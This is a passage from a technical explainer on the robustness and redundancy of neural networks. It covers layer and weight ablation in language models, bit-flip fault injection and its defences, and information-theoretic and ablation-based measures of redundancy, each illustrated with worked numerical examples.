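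This result can be consistent with the high tolerance that Lad and colleagues found, because they averaged over a million tokens, while Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest effect at any token in ten problems. A layer can have little effect on most tokens and a large effect on a few. The models also differed in size, and the largest that Lad and colleagues damaged had 6.9 billion weights.

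In a second experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only for the earlier tokens of a text and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had hardly any effect, apart from a few layers near the top. Damage to the second half mainly affects the word the model is about to produce.

### Which tasks fail first

According to Csordás and colleagues, earlier studies of skipping and reordering layers agree that maths is the main exception to models' tolerance of these changes. Removing half the layers had little effect on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge, but a larger effect on maths.

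Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, found a similar pattern in models that aren't pure transformers. One of them, Falcon-H1-0.5B, has 36 blocks, each with an attention path and a Mamba path side by side. They removed one kind of path from the first, middle or last third of the blocks. This table compares MMLU with GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It gives the share of intact performance that survived, after subtracting the 25% that guessing would achieve on MMLU:

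| Paths removed | MMLU kept | GSM8K kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba, first third | 2% | 5% |
| Mamba, middle third | 64% | 70% |
| Mamba, last third | 91% | 40% |
| Attention, first third | 9% | 10% |
| Attention, middle third | 60% | 0% |
| Attention, last third | 95% | 65% |

Damage early in the network destroyed almost all of the model's abilities. Late damage hardly affected general knowledge but reduced maths performance by a third or more. The maths figures are rough because Borobia and colleagues tested each damaged model on only 50 problems, but removing the middle attention paths reduced the maths score to zero, a drop too large to be due to sampling error.

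The reason maths is fragile is less clear. The usual explanation is that a multi-step problem needs many layers, because each step depends on a result that an earlier layer must compute first. Csordás and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. Their *depth score*, the average position of the layers that mattered, weighted by how much each one mattered, did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of steps in factual questions. They used 20 examples at each level, so they could have missed a small rise, but a strong dependence on depth should have been visible.

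Maths problems may be a harsher test than MMLU. An MMLU answer is one letter, while a worked solution can run to a hundred tokens, and one wrong digit can spoil it. If damage gives each token a 1% chance of a mistake that ruins the answer, a one-token answer avoids such a mistake 99% of the time and a hundred-token answer 37%. Csordás and colleagues would not have seen this effect, because they ran the same fixed text through the intact and damaged models, so an early mistake could not lead to later ones. Turning the maths problems into four-choice questions with one-letter answers would help separate the two explanations.

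### Single points of failure

Borobia and colleagues also removed random layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a 24-layer hybrid, to see whether removing its 6 attention layers did more harm than removing any 6 layers. Removing the attention layers raised perplexity from 7.6 to 625, while random removals raised it to 41,154 on average, so attention seemed far less important than a typical set of layers.

However, that average came from five random draws. One draw included the first layer and gave a perplexity of 204,370, while the other four averaged 350. In those four, removing random layers did less harm than removing attention, which reverses the conclusion. Borobia and colleagues report the outlier and advise caution.

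The same problem affects the comparison with a pure transformer, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Removing 6 random layers increased the transformer's perplexity by a factor about 119 times as large as the hybrid's. But a random draw of 6 layers from 24 has a one in four chance of including the first, so a few draws that include it could produce much of this gap. Reporting the result of every draw, or at least the median, would make such comparisons easier to interpret.

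A single point of failure can be much smaller than a layer. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found individual weights whose removal destroys a model's ability to write. When they set one such weight in Llama-7B to zero, perplexity rose about a thousandfold and accuracy on standard tests fell to the level of guessing. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights lowered accuracy by no more than a few percentage points.

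Random removal would almost never reveal this weight's importance. The model has nearly 7 billion weights, so deleting a thousand at random would have about a one in 7 million chance of including it. Even deleting a random 1% would miss it 99 times out of 100. Yu and colleagues instead found such weights by looking for extreme spikes in the activations during a single run of the network.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied spikes of this kind in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. A handful of activations were up to 100,000 times larger than typical ones, and their values barely changed from one input to another. Setting them to zero destroyed the model's performance, but setting them to their averages did almost no harm. The model evidently relied on their constant value and not on the small variation around it. These activations would therefore appear vital on a damage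 curve drawn with zero ablation but dispensable on one drawn with mean ablation.

### Damage to the input

An experimenter can also leave the network alone and damage what it reads. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained a small ten-layer transformer to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. It saw only intact sequences in training. They then replaced some of the numbers with zeros, always leaving the last one intact, and checked whether the model still gave the right next number:

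| Numbers replaced | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 94.9% |
| 30% | 67.0% |
| 50% | 22.6% |

Joining these points with straight lines gives an average accuracy of about 70% between 0% and 50% corruption. Garg and Beck also summarise the curve by the corruption rate at which accuracy falls to 50%, which was 40% for this model. After further training on sequences with half their numbers corrupted, that rate rose to 90%, and accuracy on intact sequences remained at 99.7%.

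A curve like this depends on the redundancy of the input as well as on the network. In a sequence with a constant step, the last number and any two adjacent intact numbers are enough to work out the answer. If we zero half the numbers in a sequence of 40, about ten adjacent pairs usually stay intact. In sequences of this kind, the low accuracy at 50% corruption therefore comes mainly from the network failing to use the remaining numbers, rather than from missing information.

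To study how corruption affects the network, Garg and Beck ran it on a corrupted sequence and replaced its activations at chosen positions with those from the intact sequence. In the first layer, doing this at a corrupted position changed the right answer's logit about 20 times as much as doing it at an intact one. A few layers later, replacing activations at the intact positions had the larger effect, and by the late layers nearly all of the effect came from the last position, where the model makes its prediction. So the effect of the corruption spreads from the corrupted positions to the rest of the sequence and then to the output. Garg and Beck call this process restoration, but the pattern doesn't require a special repair mechanism, since a network that pools evidence from many positions would probably produce something similar.

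They also made all eight heads in one layer at a time spread their attention evenly over the preceding tokens. With 10% of the numbers corrupted, accuracy averaged 95.3% across the ten layers tested, compared with 94.9% with the heads unchanged. If any one layer's attention pattern had been indispensable, the average would have fallen to about 85%.

Garg and Beck repeated the input tests on five language models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. Deleting words or replacing them with words like "the" and "of" reduced performance the most, scrambling spelling reduced it less, and adding irrelevant sentences reduced it the least. Performance fell more on questions about a passage of text than on multiple-choice science and common-sense questions. But the multiple-choice tests left the answer choices intact, and a model may be able to pick a sensible option without understanding the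 whole question. The difference between tasks may therefore partly reflect how useful the remaining text was.

### What a flat curve can mean

A damage curve is flat when the score does not fall as parts are removed. This doesn't show that other components compensated, because the removed parts may have been idle or doing something the test did not measure.

Borobia and colleagues describe TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, as the most robust of their five tests. Falcon-H1-0.5B scored 22.3% on it when intact and 26.3% after they removed every Mamba path. But the same damage reduced the model to guessing on MMLU and multiplied its perplexity by 53. The TruthfulQA score held up because it was already so low that it had almost no room to fall, not because a redundant component preserved the model's ability to avoid misconceptions.

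A test can also be so easy that removing parts shrinks the model's margins without changing any answers. Plotting the logit difference alongside accuracy is a simple way to check for this. Harder questions and a wider range of tasks help too, because a component that is unused in one task may be essential in another.

Steep curves also need careful interpretation, and the same graph should show size-matched nulls for comparison. If the curve stays flat on demanding tests with a sensitive score, redundancy is a reasonable hypothesis. Confirming it requires finding the components that could perform the removed part's function and testing whether they can replace it.

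## Testing tolerance to hardware faults

The chips that run a neural network can fail in ordinary use, unlike the network's attention heads. Radiation can flip a bit in a memory cell, and a defective arithmetic unit can return the wrong product. The engineering terms for failure apply literally to these events.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between failures, errors and faults. A *failure* occurs when a system stops delivering correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the cause of the error. For example, a memory cell stuck at 0 is a fault, which is *dormant* as long as the cell is meant to hold a 0. If the cell stores part of a weight and should hold a 1, the stored weight is wrong, which is an error. The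 system fails if the wrong weight then changes the answer a user receives, but many errors never cause a failure.

A *transient* fault, such as a particle strike, happens once and passes. A *permanent* fault, such as a broken multiplier, stays until someone replaces the part, and an *intermittent* one comes and goes. Any of them can cause *silent data corruption*, in which the hardware returns a wrong result without reporting an error. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), the cases in large training runs usually come from hidden defects that corrupt results only under certain conditions or after long use.

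### A guarantee for one layer

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, calculated how many neurons can crash before a network's output becomes unacceptable. Their network approximates a target function. The function's values and each neuron's output lie between 0 and 1, and a crashed neuron outputs 0. The intact network has an error of at most ε′, and the user can accept an error of up to ε.

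If the network has one layer, its output is

output = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w_N y_N

where the y's are the neurons' outputs and the w's are the weights on them. When neuron i crashes, the output loses wᵢyᵢ. Since yᵢ is at most 1, this loss is no larger than w_max, the size of the largest weight. If n neurons crash, the output therefore moves by at most n × w_max, and the total error is at most ε′ + n × w_max. This stays within the tolerance if

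n ≤ (ε − ε′) ÷ w_max

For example, if the tolerance is 0.1, the intact network's error is at most 0.02 and the largest weight is 0.01, then any 8 neurons can crash without breaking the tolerance, because (0.1 − 0.02) ÷ 0.01 = 8. A ninth crash could push the error past the tolerance, but only on an input where the nine neurons contributed more than 0.08 of their maximum 0.09 to the output and the intact network's error was already more than 0.01 in the same direction as the change caused by the crashes.

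The difference ε − ε′ is a passive reserve. A network that is only just accurate enough has no reserve, so the formula doesn't guarantee its accuracy after even one crash. Splitting every neuron into two identical ones with half the weight doubles the number of crashes the network is guaranteed to tolerate, from 8 to 16, but it also doubles the number of neurons, so the share that can fail stays the same.

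### Why the guarantee is weak for deep networks

In a deeper network, an error in one layer passes through all the later ones. Each later neuron multiplies the errors it receives by its weights and adds them up. Its activation function can then multiply the result by at most K, the function's steepest slope. A layer of N neurons with largest weight w can therefore multiply an error by up to K × N × w. If f neurons crash in layer l of an L-layer network, and the later layers are intact and alike, the bound is

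output error ≤ f × w_out × (K × N × w)^(L − l)

where w_out is the largest weight on the final output. If several layers contain crashed neurons, the full formula adds up a term of this kind for each.

Suppose K is 0.25, as it is for a common S-shaped activation function, and each layer has 1,000 neurons and a largest weight of 0.1. Each layer can then multiply the error by 25. If one neuron crashes ten layers before the last and w_out is 0.01, the bound is 0.01 × 25¹⁰, or about a trillion. The bound is useless because the output is supposed to lie between 0 and 1.

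The bound is so loose because it assumes that every later neuron has the largest possible weights, operates at the steepest point of its activation function and pushes the output in the same direction. In a trained network, most weights are smaller and many of the effects cancel. The bound also covers the failure of the most damaging set of neurons, which random faults would rarely hit.

El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, therefore set a weaker requirement, calling a network fault tolerant if the extra loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ. To estimate that probability, they assume that failures are rare, layers are wide and neighbouring neurons compute similar things. They illustrate the best and worst cases with two simple networks, one that averages n inputs and one that copies a single input.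 With 1,000 inputs, all equal to 1, that each fail with probability 0.001, both networks lose 0.1% of their output on average. But the averaging network rarely loses more than 0.4%, while the copying network loses its entire output one time in a thousand.

These guarantees don't transfer directly to current language models, partly because the outputs of their neurons usually have no upper limit. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also proved that if a faulty neuron can send an arbitrarily large value, no network can tolerate even one such neuron. Computer number formats impose a limit, but it can be extremely high.

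### What one flipped bit does

Many language models use a 16-bit number format called bfloat16. One bit gives the sign, eight give an exponent e and seven give a fraction m:

value = ± 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m ÷ 128)

For 0.5, e is 126 and m is 0. In binary, 126 is 01111110. Flipping its first bit gives 11111110, which is 254, so the value becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction gives only 0.504. Other formats limit the damage:

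| Format of the stored 0.5 | After the worst flip | After flipping the lowest bit |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 0.504 |
| float16 | 32,768 | 0.5005 |
| 8-bit integer, in steps of 1/128 | −0.5 | 0.508 |

Float16 has only five exponent bits, so its largest value is 65,504. An 8-bit integer has no exponent. It stores a whole number between −128 and 127, which the program multiplies by a fixed step, so no single flip in this example can change the value by more than 1. (A fault in the step itself would affect every number that shares it.)

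The effect also depends on the original value. In bfloat16, the top exponent bit is 0 for every number smaller than 2, so flipping it usually produces an enormous number. For a number such as 3, the bit is already 1, and flipping it gives almost zero, which is equivalent to ablating a single weight or activation and is usually harmless.

### Injecting faults

To measure how a real network responds, experimenters cause faults on purpose:

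1. Run the intact model and record its output. Turn off random sampling, so that any later difference comes from the fault.
2. Choose the kind of fault. Changing a stored weight imitates a memory fault and affects the whole run. Changing one activation imitates a computation fault and happens only once.
3. Pick a layer, a number within it and a bit at random. If the model writes a long answer, pick a token as well.
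4. Flip the bit and run the task.
5. Classify the outcome as masked (the answer is unaffected), degraded (it is worse but usable) or failed (it is wrong, or the program crashes).
6. Restore the bit and repeat with new random choices.

Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, injected more than 13 million faults in this way, including 1,000 for each multiple-choice or maths question. They gave every location in the layers they tested an equal chance of receiving a fault. Equal probabilities are easier to justify here than for attention heads, because memory cells are physically much alike. For memory faults, they flipped two bits at once, because error-correcting memory repairs single-bit flips.

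If a share p of n injections fail, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For 30 failures in 1,000 injections, this gives 3% ± 1.1%. If there are no failures, the formula wrongly gives an interval of zero width. A better upper limit is then 3 ÷ n, or 0.3% for 1,000 injections. As with random deletion, a test with no failures can easily have missed a super weight. The interval also applies only to the prompts tested, because a thousand injections on one question don't show how faults affect another.

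Studies also define failure differently. For multiple-choice and maths questions, Sun and colleagues count a failure when the final answer is wrong. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, count a failure when any token differs from the intact model's output. Their definition includes harmless rewordings, so we can't compare the two studies' failure rates directly.

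### Which bits matter

Chai and colleagues injected faults into the instructions of a graphics processor while it ran six models with between 124 million and 3.2 billion weights. On average, one fault changed the output or crashed the program in 21.7% of runs, and eight faults did so in 85.6%. If each fault independently had a 21.7% chance of doing harm, eight faults would do so in 1 − 0.783⁸, or 85.9%, of runs, so there is little sign that the first faults made the models more vulnerable to the rest. Many of the failures were crashes, typically because the fault had corrupted a memory address. Experiments that change only weights and activations don't capture these crashes.

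Silent errors, meaning wrong outputs without a crash, came mainly from flips of the top exponent bit. Flipping that bit caused silent errors in about 24% of runs on the GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 models, compared with less than 1% for the low-order bits. One flip turned roughly 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷, and the error spread through later calculations.

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, found the same pattern in float16. On a set of yes-or-no questions, flipping the top exponent bit reduced the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini from 84.0% to 62.8%, while flipping any other bit left it above 80%. They rank integers as the most tolerant format, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. Float32 probably ranks above bfloat16 because, although their exponents are the same size, a random flip hits the top exponent bit one time in 32 in float32 and one time in 16 in bfloat16.

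Bit flips reduce performance only slightly on average because most hit less important bits. Over 13 tasks, Phi-3.5-mini scored 65.5% intact, 64.0% with one flipped bit in a weight and 61.9% with two in the same weight. Sun and colleagues found that performance fell by an average of 2.28% relative to the intact model, and by at most 13.09%. They also warn that accuracy can look normal when the generated text is clearly worse.

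### Which layers and models are vulnerable

Huang and colleagues found that faults in the last three or four blocks did the most harm. When they injected faults into Phi-3.5-mini during a science test, its accuracy was 81.3–82.2% with faults in the first 29 blocks and 80.2–80.4% with faults in the last three. They conclude that later layers partly correct earlier errors. But Chai and colleagues found some of the most vulnerable layers at the start of the network, including the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B, where the error rate approached 30%. Chai and colleagues defined failure more strictly, which may explain the difference, since an early error has more layers to spread through and change some of the wording.

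The component that turns the final list of activations into logits was the most vulnerable component in every model Chai and colleagues tested. In the smallest Qwen3 model, more than 18% of the errors that reached this component's output changed the model's answer. The figure for normalisation layers was generally below 2%. This difference fits the idea that later layers correct errors, because no layers come after the logits.

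Huang and colleagues also compared the parts of the last block and found that errors did the least damage in the layer that expands the list of activations and the most in the layer that compresses it back to its normal length. They suggest that compression concentrates errors, but the compressing layer is also the last step of the block, so its position could explain the result equally well.

The evidence is mixed on whether mixture-of-experts models tolerate faults better than models without experts. When Huang and colleagues corrupted a weight while the model read the prompt, a Phi mixture-of-experts model lost 0.7 percentage points on the science test, and one without experts lost 1.4. The mixture-of-experts model used only 20–30% of its experts on these tests, so many faults fell in unused experts and had no effect. Sun and colleagues found that their mixture-of-experts model was less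 reliable on multiple-choice questions, where a fault could send a token to the wrong expert, but more reliable when writing longer answers. Each study compared only one pair of models.

Sun and colleagues also found that faults reduced performance more on tasks that required more complex reasoning. However, asking a model to write out its reasoning made it more reliable, because the model could sometimes recover from a corrupted token.

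### Silent corruption during training

A transient computation fault affects at most the current answer when a trained model is in use, but during training it can change the weights, so that all later steps start from the wrong values. To study real defects, *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* compared healthy machines with ones that a monitoring system had flagged as unhealthy. Both ran the same training with software that always gives the same result on working hardware, so any difference came from the defect.

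*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) studied intermittent corruption in models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. Some faults spread invalid numbers through the calculation or caused brief jumps in the loss. Others left the weights permanently different from those of a fault-free run.

The location of a fault matters more in the forward pass of training than in the backward pass. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that forward-pass faults caused lasting deviations when they hit the calculation of how much attention to give each token. In the backward pass, the harm depended mainly on the exponents of the numbers involved and much less on where the fault occurred.

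### Adding protection

Engineers protect networks by adding calculations that detect faults or limit their effects. These calculations fully meet the ISO 24765 definition of redundancy because engineers add them to deal with failures.

A *range check* records the smallest and largest activations that each layer normally produces, then looks for values outside that range. In an example from *FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a fault changes a 1 to a 9, which is above the layer's maximum, so the check replaces it with 0. This doesn't restore the original value, but it turns a potentially enormous error into a small ablation. The check also supplies the upper limit that El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's guarantee needs. It can't detect errors within the normal range, which has to be very wide in layers with massive activations.

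A *checksum* tests whether a matrix multiplication is correct. Suppose a layer multiplies activations A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by weights W, with rows (2, 0) and (1, 1). The result has rows (4, 2) and (10, 4), and its columns add up to (14, 6). We can get the same totals by adding up the columns of A first, which gives (4, 6), and multiplying that row by W. If a fault changes the 10 to 26, the first column adds up to 30 instead of 14, and the totals no longer match. In practice the program must allow for small rounding differences. This version misses weights that were already wrong in memory, because both calculations use the same wrong weights and the totals still match. Detecting those requires a checksum saved when the weights were correct.

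Checking every multiplication adds a lot of overhead, so Huang and colleagues checked only layers that compress the list or preserve its length. This prevented 80–90% of the accuracy loss while covering about 31% of the multiplication work. They estimated the overhead from the number of operations and didn't measure the running time. ATTNChecker, a tool described in *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), reduces the overhead by building checksums into the code that computes attention.

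*Duplicated computation* runs the same step twice and compares the results. Huang and colleagues generated the first token of each answer twice and started again if the copies differed. This caught 82.2% of the harmful faults and increased the time to the first token by 3.37%. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the stored context that both copies used. A third copy would allow a majority vote, so the program could correct an error without starting again.

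Altenbernd and Wiesner repeat the latest training step when a weight update looks suspicious. Xia and colleagues repeat the vulnerable attention calculations and add other checks, which together slow training by 1.65–6.76%. Repeating a step on the same chip works for transient faults, but a permanent defect may produce the same wrong result twice, so the second run should use a different chip.

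## Testing whether parts are redundant

Researchers have called two parts of a network "redundant" when they look alike, carry the same information, or can do each other's job. A test for one of these properties can give the wrong answer about another. Suppose two neurons always have the same value, which shows whether the current word is a name, but the later layers read only the first. Deleting the second neuron does no harm, but deleting the first destroys the function, so the second can't serve as a backup even though it carries the same information. Parts can also do each other's job without looking alike, as a boat's sails and oars do.

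A function survives the loss of a part only if something else can do that part's job. Tests that measure similarity or information don't check this directly, but they are popular because they require only recordings of the undamaged network.

### Do the parts look alike?

The simplest measure of likeness is the correlation between two neurons' outputs over many inputs. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020), Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues grouped strongly correlated neurons in the language models BERT and XLNet and concluded that 85% of neurons were redundant. They also found that a small classifier trained on the activations for one task could do without at least 92% of the neurons. But that classifier was trained on the neurons that were left, while the network's own later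 layers have fixed weights and can't adapt.

Other methods compare whole layers. A common one measures how similar a layer's activations are for every pair of inputs, does the same for a second layer, and compares the two sets of similarities. In networks where each layer adds its output to a running total, such as transformers, neighbouring layers can look alike even when each contributes something new. For example, if the total has a length of 100 and a layer adds a contribution of length 10 at right angles to it, the cosine of the angle between the old and new totals is 100 ÷ √(100² + 10²) ≈ 0.995, where 1 means the same direction. Comparing what the layers add is more informative than comparing the totals.

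In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023), Nanda, Speicher and colleagues found that a layer can be redundant without containing obvious copies. They trained a simple new classifier on a random 20% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer of an image classifier, to sort a different set of images into ten classes. Its accuracy was within 5% of that of a classifier trained on the whole layer. They use the term *diffused redundancy* to mean that any random subset of neurons above a certain size, which depends on the task, does nearly as well as the full layer.

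A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose each of 2,000 neurons carries a weak signal, +0.5 for cats and −0.5 for dogs, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 5. One neuron identifies the animal correctly 54% of the time. The average of 400 random neurons is right about 98% of the time, and the average of all 2,000 is almost always right. Yet the correlation between any two neurons is only 0.01, so a search for similar pairs would find none.

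### Do they carry the same information?

*Mutual information* measures how much one quantity tells us about another. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, so a recording that reveals the result provides 1 bit and an unrelated recording provides none. *Partial information decomposition* splits what two components, X₁ and X₂, tell us about a target into shares:

information from both = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

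information from X₁ alone = redundant + unique to X₁

information from X₂ alone = redundant + unique to X₂

Redundant information is available from either component alone, while synergistic information is available only from both together. In the first row below, both components are copies of the target bit. In the second, the target is 1 if the components differ and 0 if they match (XOR).

| Target | X₁ alone | X₂ alone | Both | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
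|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR of two random bits | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These two cases have only one solution if no share can be negative. Most other cases have more than one because there are three equations and four unknowns (Riedl and Rosas, 2026, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*). Researchers therefore have to define one of the shares, usually redundancy. A common definition is the smaller of the amounts of information that X₁ and X₂ each provide alone.

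This rule can count unrelated information as redundant. Suppose the components are two separate coin tosses and the target is the pair of results. Each component provides 1 bit and together they provide 2. Intuitively each bit is unique, but the rule gives 1 redundant bit and 1 synergistic bit, because it doesn't distinguish the same information from the same amount of information. Riedl and Rosas regard the rule as standard for normally distributed data and as an upper limit on redundancy for other data. They also conclude that no definition of redundancy is best for every purpose, since some of the properties people want in a definition are incompatible. The number of shares also grows so quickly with the number of components that a full decomposition is impractical for six or more, so most studies analyse pairs.

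### A measure of degeneracy

Pairs are not enough to detect degeneracy, where components overlap in some of what they do. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999), in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*, proposed a measure that uses groups of every size. The experimenter injects random variation into k of a system's n elements, leaves the others alone, and measures how much information the variation gives about the output. Then:

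redundancy = (sum of the information from each element alone) − (information from all n)

degeneracy = sum over k of [average information from k elements − (k ÷ n) × information from all n]

For example, suppose three people control some lamps with switches like those on a staircase, where pressing any switch for a lamp changes it from off to on or from on to off. We let one, two or all three people press at random, and count how many bits of the final pattern of lamps their choices determine:

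| Arrangement | One person | Two people | Three people | Redundancy | Degeneracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each controls a different lamp | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All control the same lamp | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Each controls a different two of three lamps | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

In the last row, degeneracy is (2 − 1) + (3 − 2) + (3 − 3) = 2. It is highest there because any two people share one lamp but can also act separately on others, which is close to Whitacre and Bender's strict definition. In a system with only two elements, degeneracy is always half of redundancy, so the formula can't distinguish them.

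The measure depends only on what the elements do and doesn't check whether they are built differently. It also requires a lot of computation, since GPT-2-small's 144 attention heads form about 10⁴³ groups and an experimenter could test only a tiny sample of them.

### The synergistic core

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) applied information decomposition to language models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and to DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model. Each model wrote 100-token replies to six kinds of prompt, from correcting grammar to writing a comforting dialogue. At every token, they recorded the length of each attention head's output vector, or of each expert's in DeepSeek. This reduces each vector to one number, which shows roughly how strongly the head or expert was acting.

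They then took each pair of heads and measured how much information the two lengths at one token gave about those at the next. Of this information, they measured the part that stayed redundant from one token to the next and the part that stayed synergistic. They averaged each head's results over all its pairs and ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy. They then subtracted one rank from the other.

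Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found that heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, while those in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. They call this pattern a *synergistic core*, and it appeared in every model family they tested. In Pythia-1B, which they examined at different stages of training, the pattern was absent at first and developed gradually.

The synergistic heads also mattered more to the models' behaviour. Removing heads from most to least synergistic changed the models' predictions more than removing them in random order. On a set of maths problems, adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads reduced accuracy the most, and adding noise to the most redundant quarter reduced it the least. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also trained only half of a small model's heads on maths problems. Training the more synergistic half worked better than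 training the redundant half under reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The choice of half made no significant difference when the model learned from worked examples.

These experiments provide some evidence that the ranking picks out important heads, but weaker evidence about redundancy, because the length of a head's output doesn't capture its direction. The outputs (3, 4) and (4, −3) both have length 5, but they are perpendicular and could affect the later layers quite differently. Two heads could also become more active together because both respond to punctuation, even if neither could do the other's job. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that using only the length is a simplification.

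They argue that damage to the redundant heads had little effect because redundancy provides robustness. But if these heads backed one another up, adding noise to a quarter of the model's heads should have damaged many of the backups too. The small effect could instead mean that the heads did little on these problems, or that their backups were outside the group.

Synergistic heads are also concentrated in the middle layers, so their importance might come from their position. Comparing them with random heads from the same layers would test this. Anyone repeating the study would need to check which definition of redundancy it used. Its methods section gives an older definition, but Riedl and Rosas report that it used the smaller-amount rule, and Rosas worked on both papers.

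### Removing two parts together

Removing components tests their effects directly. For two components A and B, we can calculate:

interaction = damage from removing both − (damage from removing A + damage from removing B)

This table measures damage as a share of performance lost:

| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel spares | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
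| Parts in series | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Separate contributions of half each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

When two parts work in parallel and either can do the job alone, removing one does no harm. If the parts work in series, removing either one causes the full loss and removing the other as well adds nothing, so summing the damage from the two separate removals counts the same loss twice.

By this reasoning, a positive interaction is evidence for redundancy. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) defines redundancy between pairs in an equivalent way. But *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026) and *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) treat a negative interaction as evidence for redundancy. A reader who compares the papers' conclusions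 without checking their formulas could therefore mistake opposite results for agreement.

Rai and Ganguly reason that when one head is missing, a similar head partly compensates. However, this would make each single removal less harmful, so the joint damage would be larger than the sum, not smaller. A negative interaction has several other possible causes:

- The parts may be in series, or may be useful only in combination.
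- The first removal may have already pushed the score close to its minimum, leaving little for the second to destroy.
- If the formula ignores the direction of each effect, two opposing effects can partly cancel.

A positive interaction doesn't prove that a spare exists either. Suppose the right answer leads by 4 logits and each of two heads independently adds 3 of them. Removing one head leaves a lead of 1, and removing both leaves a deficit of 2. Accuracy falls from 1 to 0 only when both heads are removed, as it would with parallel spares. But the logit difference falls by 3 when either head is removed and by 6 when both are, so the interaction is zero. The accuracy result reflects the model's margin, which is a passive reserve. Experimenters should therefore measure the interaction with a score that doesn't depend on a threshold.

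#### The particle-physics model

Rai and Ganguly studied a small transformer that decides whether a spray of particles, called a jet, came from a top quark. They removed each pair of heads in turn from a set of six important attention heads and measured how far the logit difference fell. Removing the pair they considered most redundant lowered it by 0.732, while the drops from removing those two heads separately added up to 2.244.

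These numbers need checking before anyone relies on them. We can work out from the published sums that removing one head of this pair caused damage of about 1.51 and removing the other caused about 0.73. Removing both caused the same damage as removing only the less important head, and less than half the damage of removing only the more important one. The same thing happened in all four same-layer pairs, possibly because the test removed only one head of each pair.

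Pairs from different layers don't show this pattern. The most important head, which is in the first layer, had interactions of −0.31 to −0.44 with heads in the next layer. Rai and Ganguly found in a separate experiment that this head passes information to those heads, so a natural explanation for the negative sign is that they work in series.

#### The single-cell model

Kendiukhov studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on records of which genes are active in individual cells. He used *sparse autoencoders*, which re-express a layer's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. He removed features singly, in pairs and in threes, and measured the effect on features in the last layer. His measure was a ratio:

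ratio = size of the joint effect ÷ sum of the sizes of the separate effects

The combined effect divided by the sum of the separate effects averaged 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for groups of three. Of 5,000 combined effects, 94.1% were below the sum of the separate effects and 0.14% were above it. Kendiukhov concluded that the model is massively redundant and has no synergy. However, each group of three took its features from layers 0, 5 and 11, so an early feature may have acted partly through a later one. The ratio also ignores whether each effect is positive or negative. If removing one feature raises a target by 1 and removing another lowers it by 0.5, removing both raises it by 0.5 when the effects add. The ratio is then 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 0.33, even though the combined effect equals the sum of the separate ones once their signs are counted.

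One comparison in the study also suggests that the ratio does not measure redundancy. Seven of the groups each contained features linked to a single biological process, and one mixed features from two processes. If the ratio measured redundancy, the mixed group should have had a higher ratio than the others. Its ratio was 0.56, slightly below their average of 0.59. A single group is weak evidence, but more groups of unrelated features would be a useful control.

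### Keeping redundancy and synergy apart

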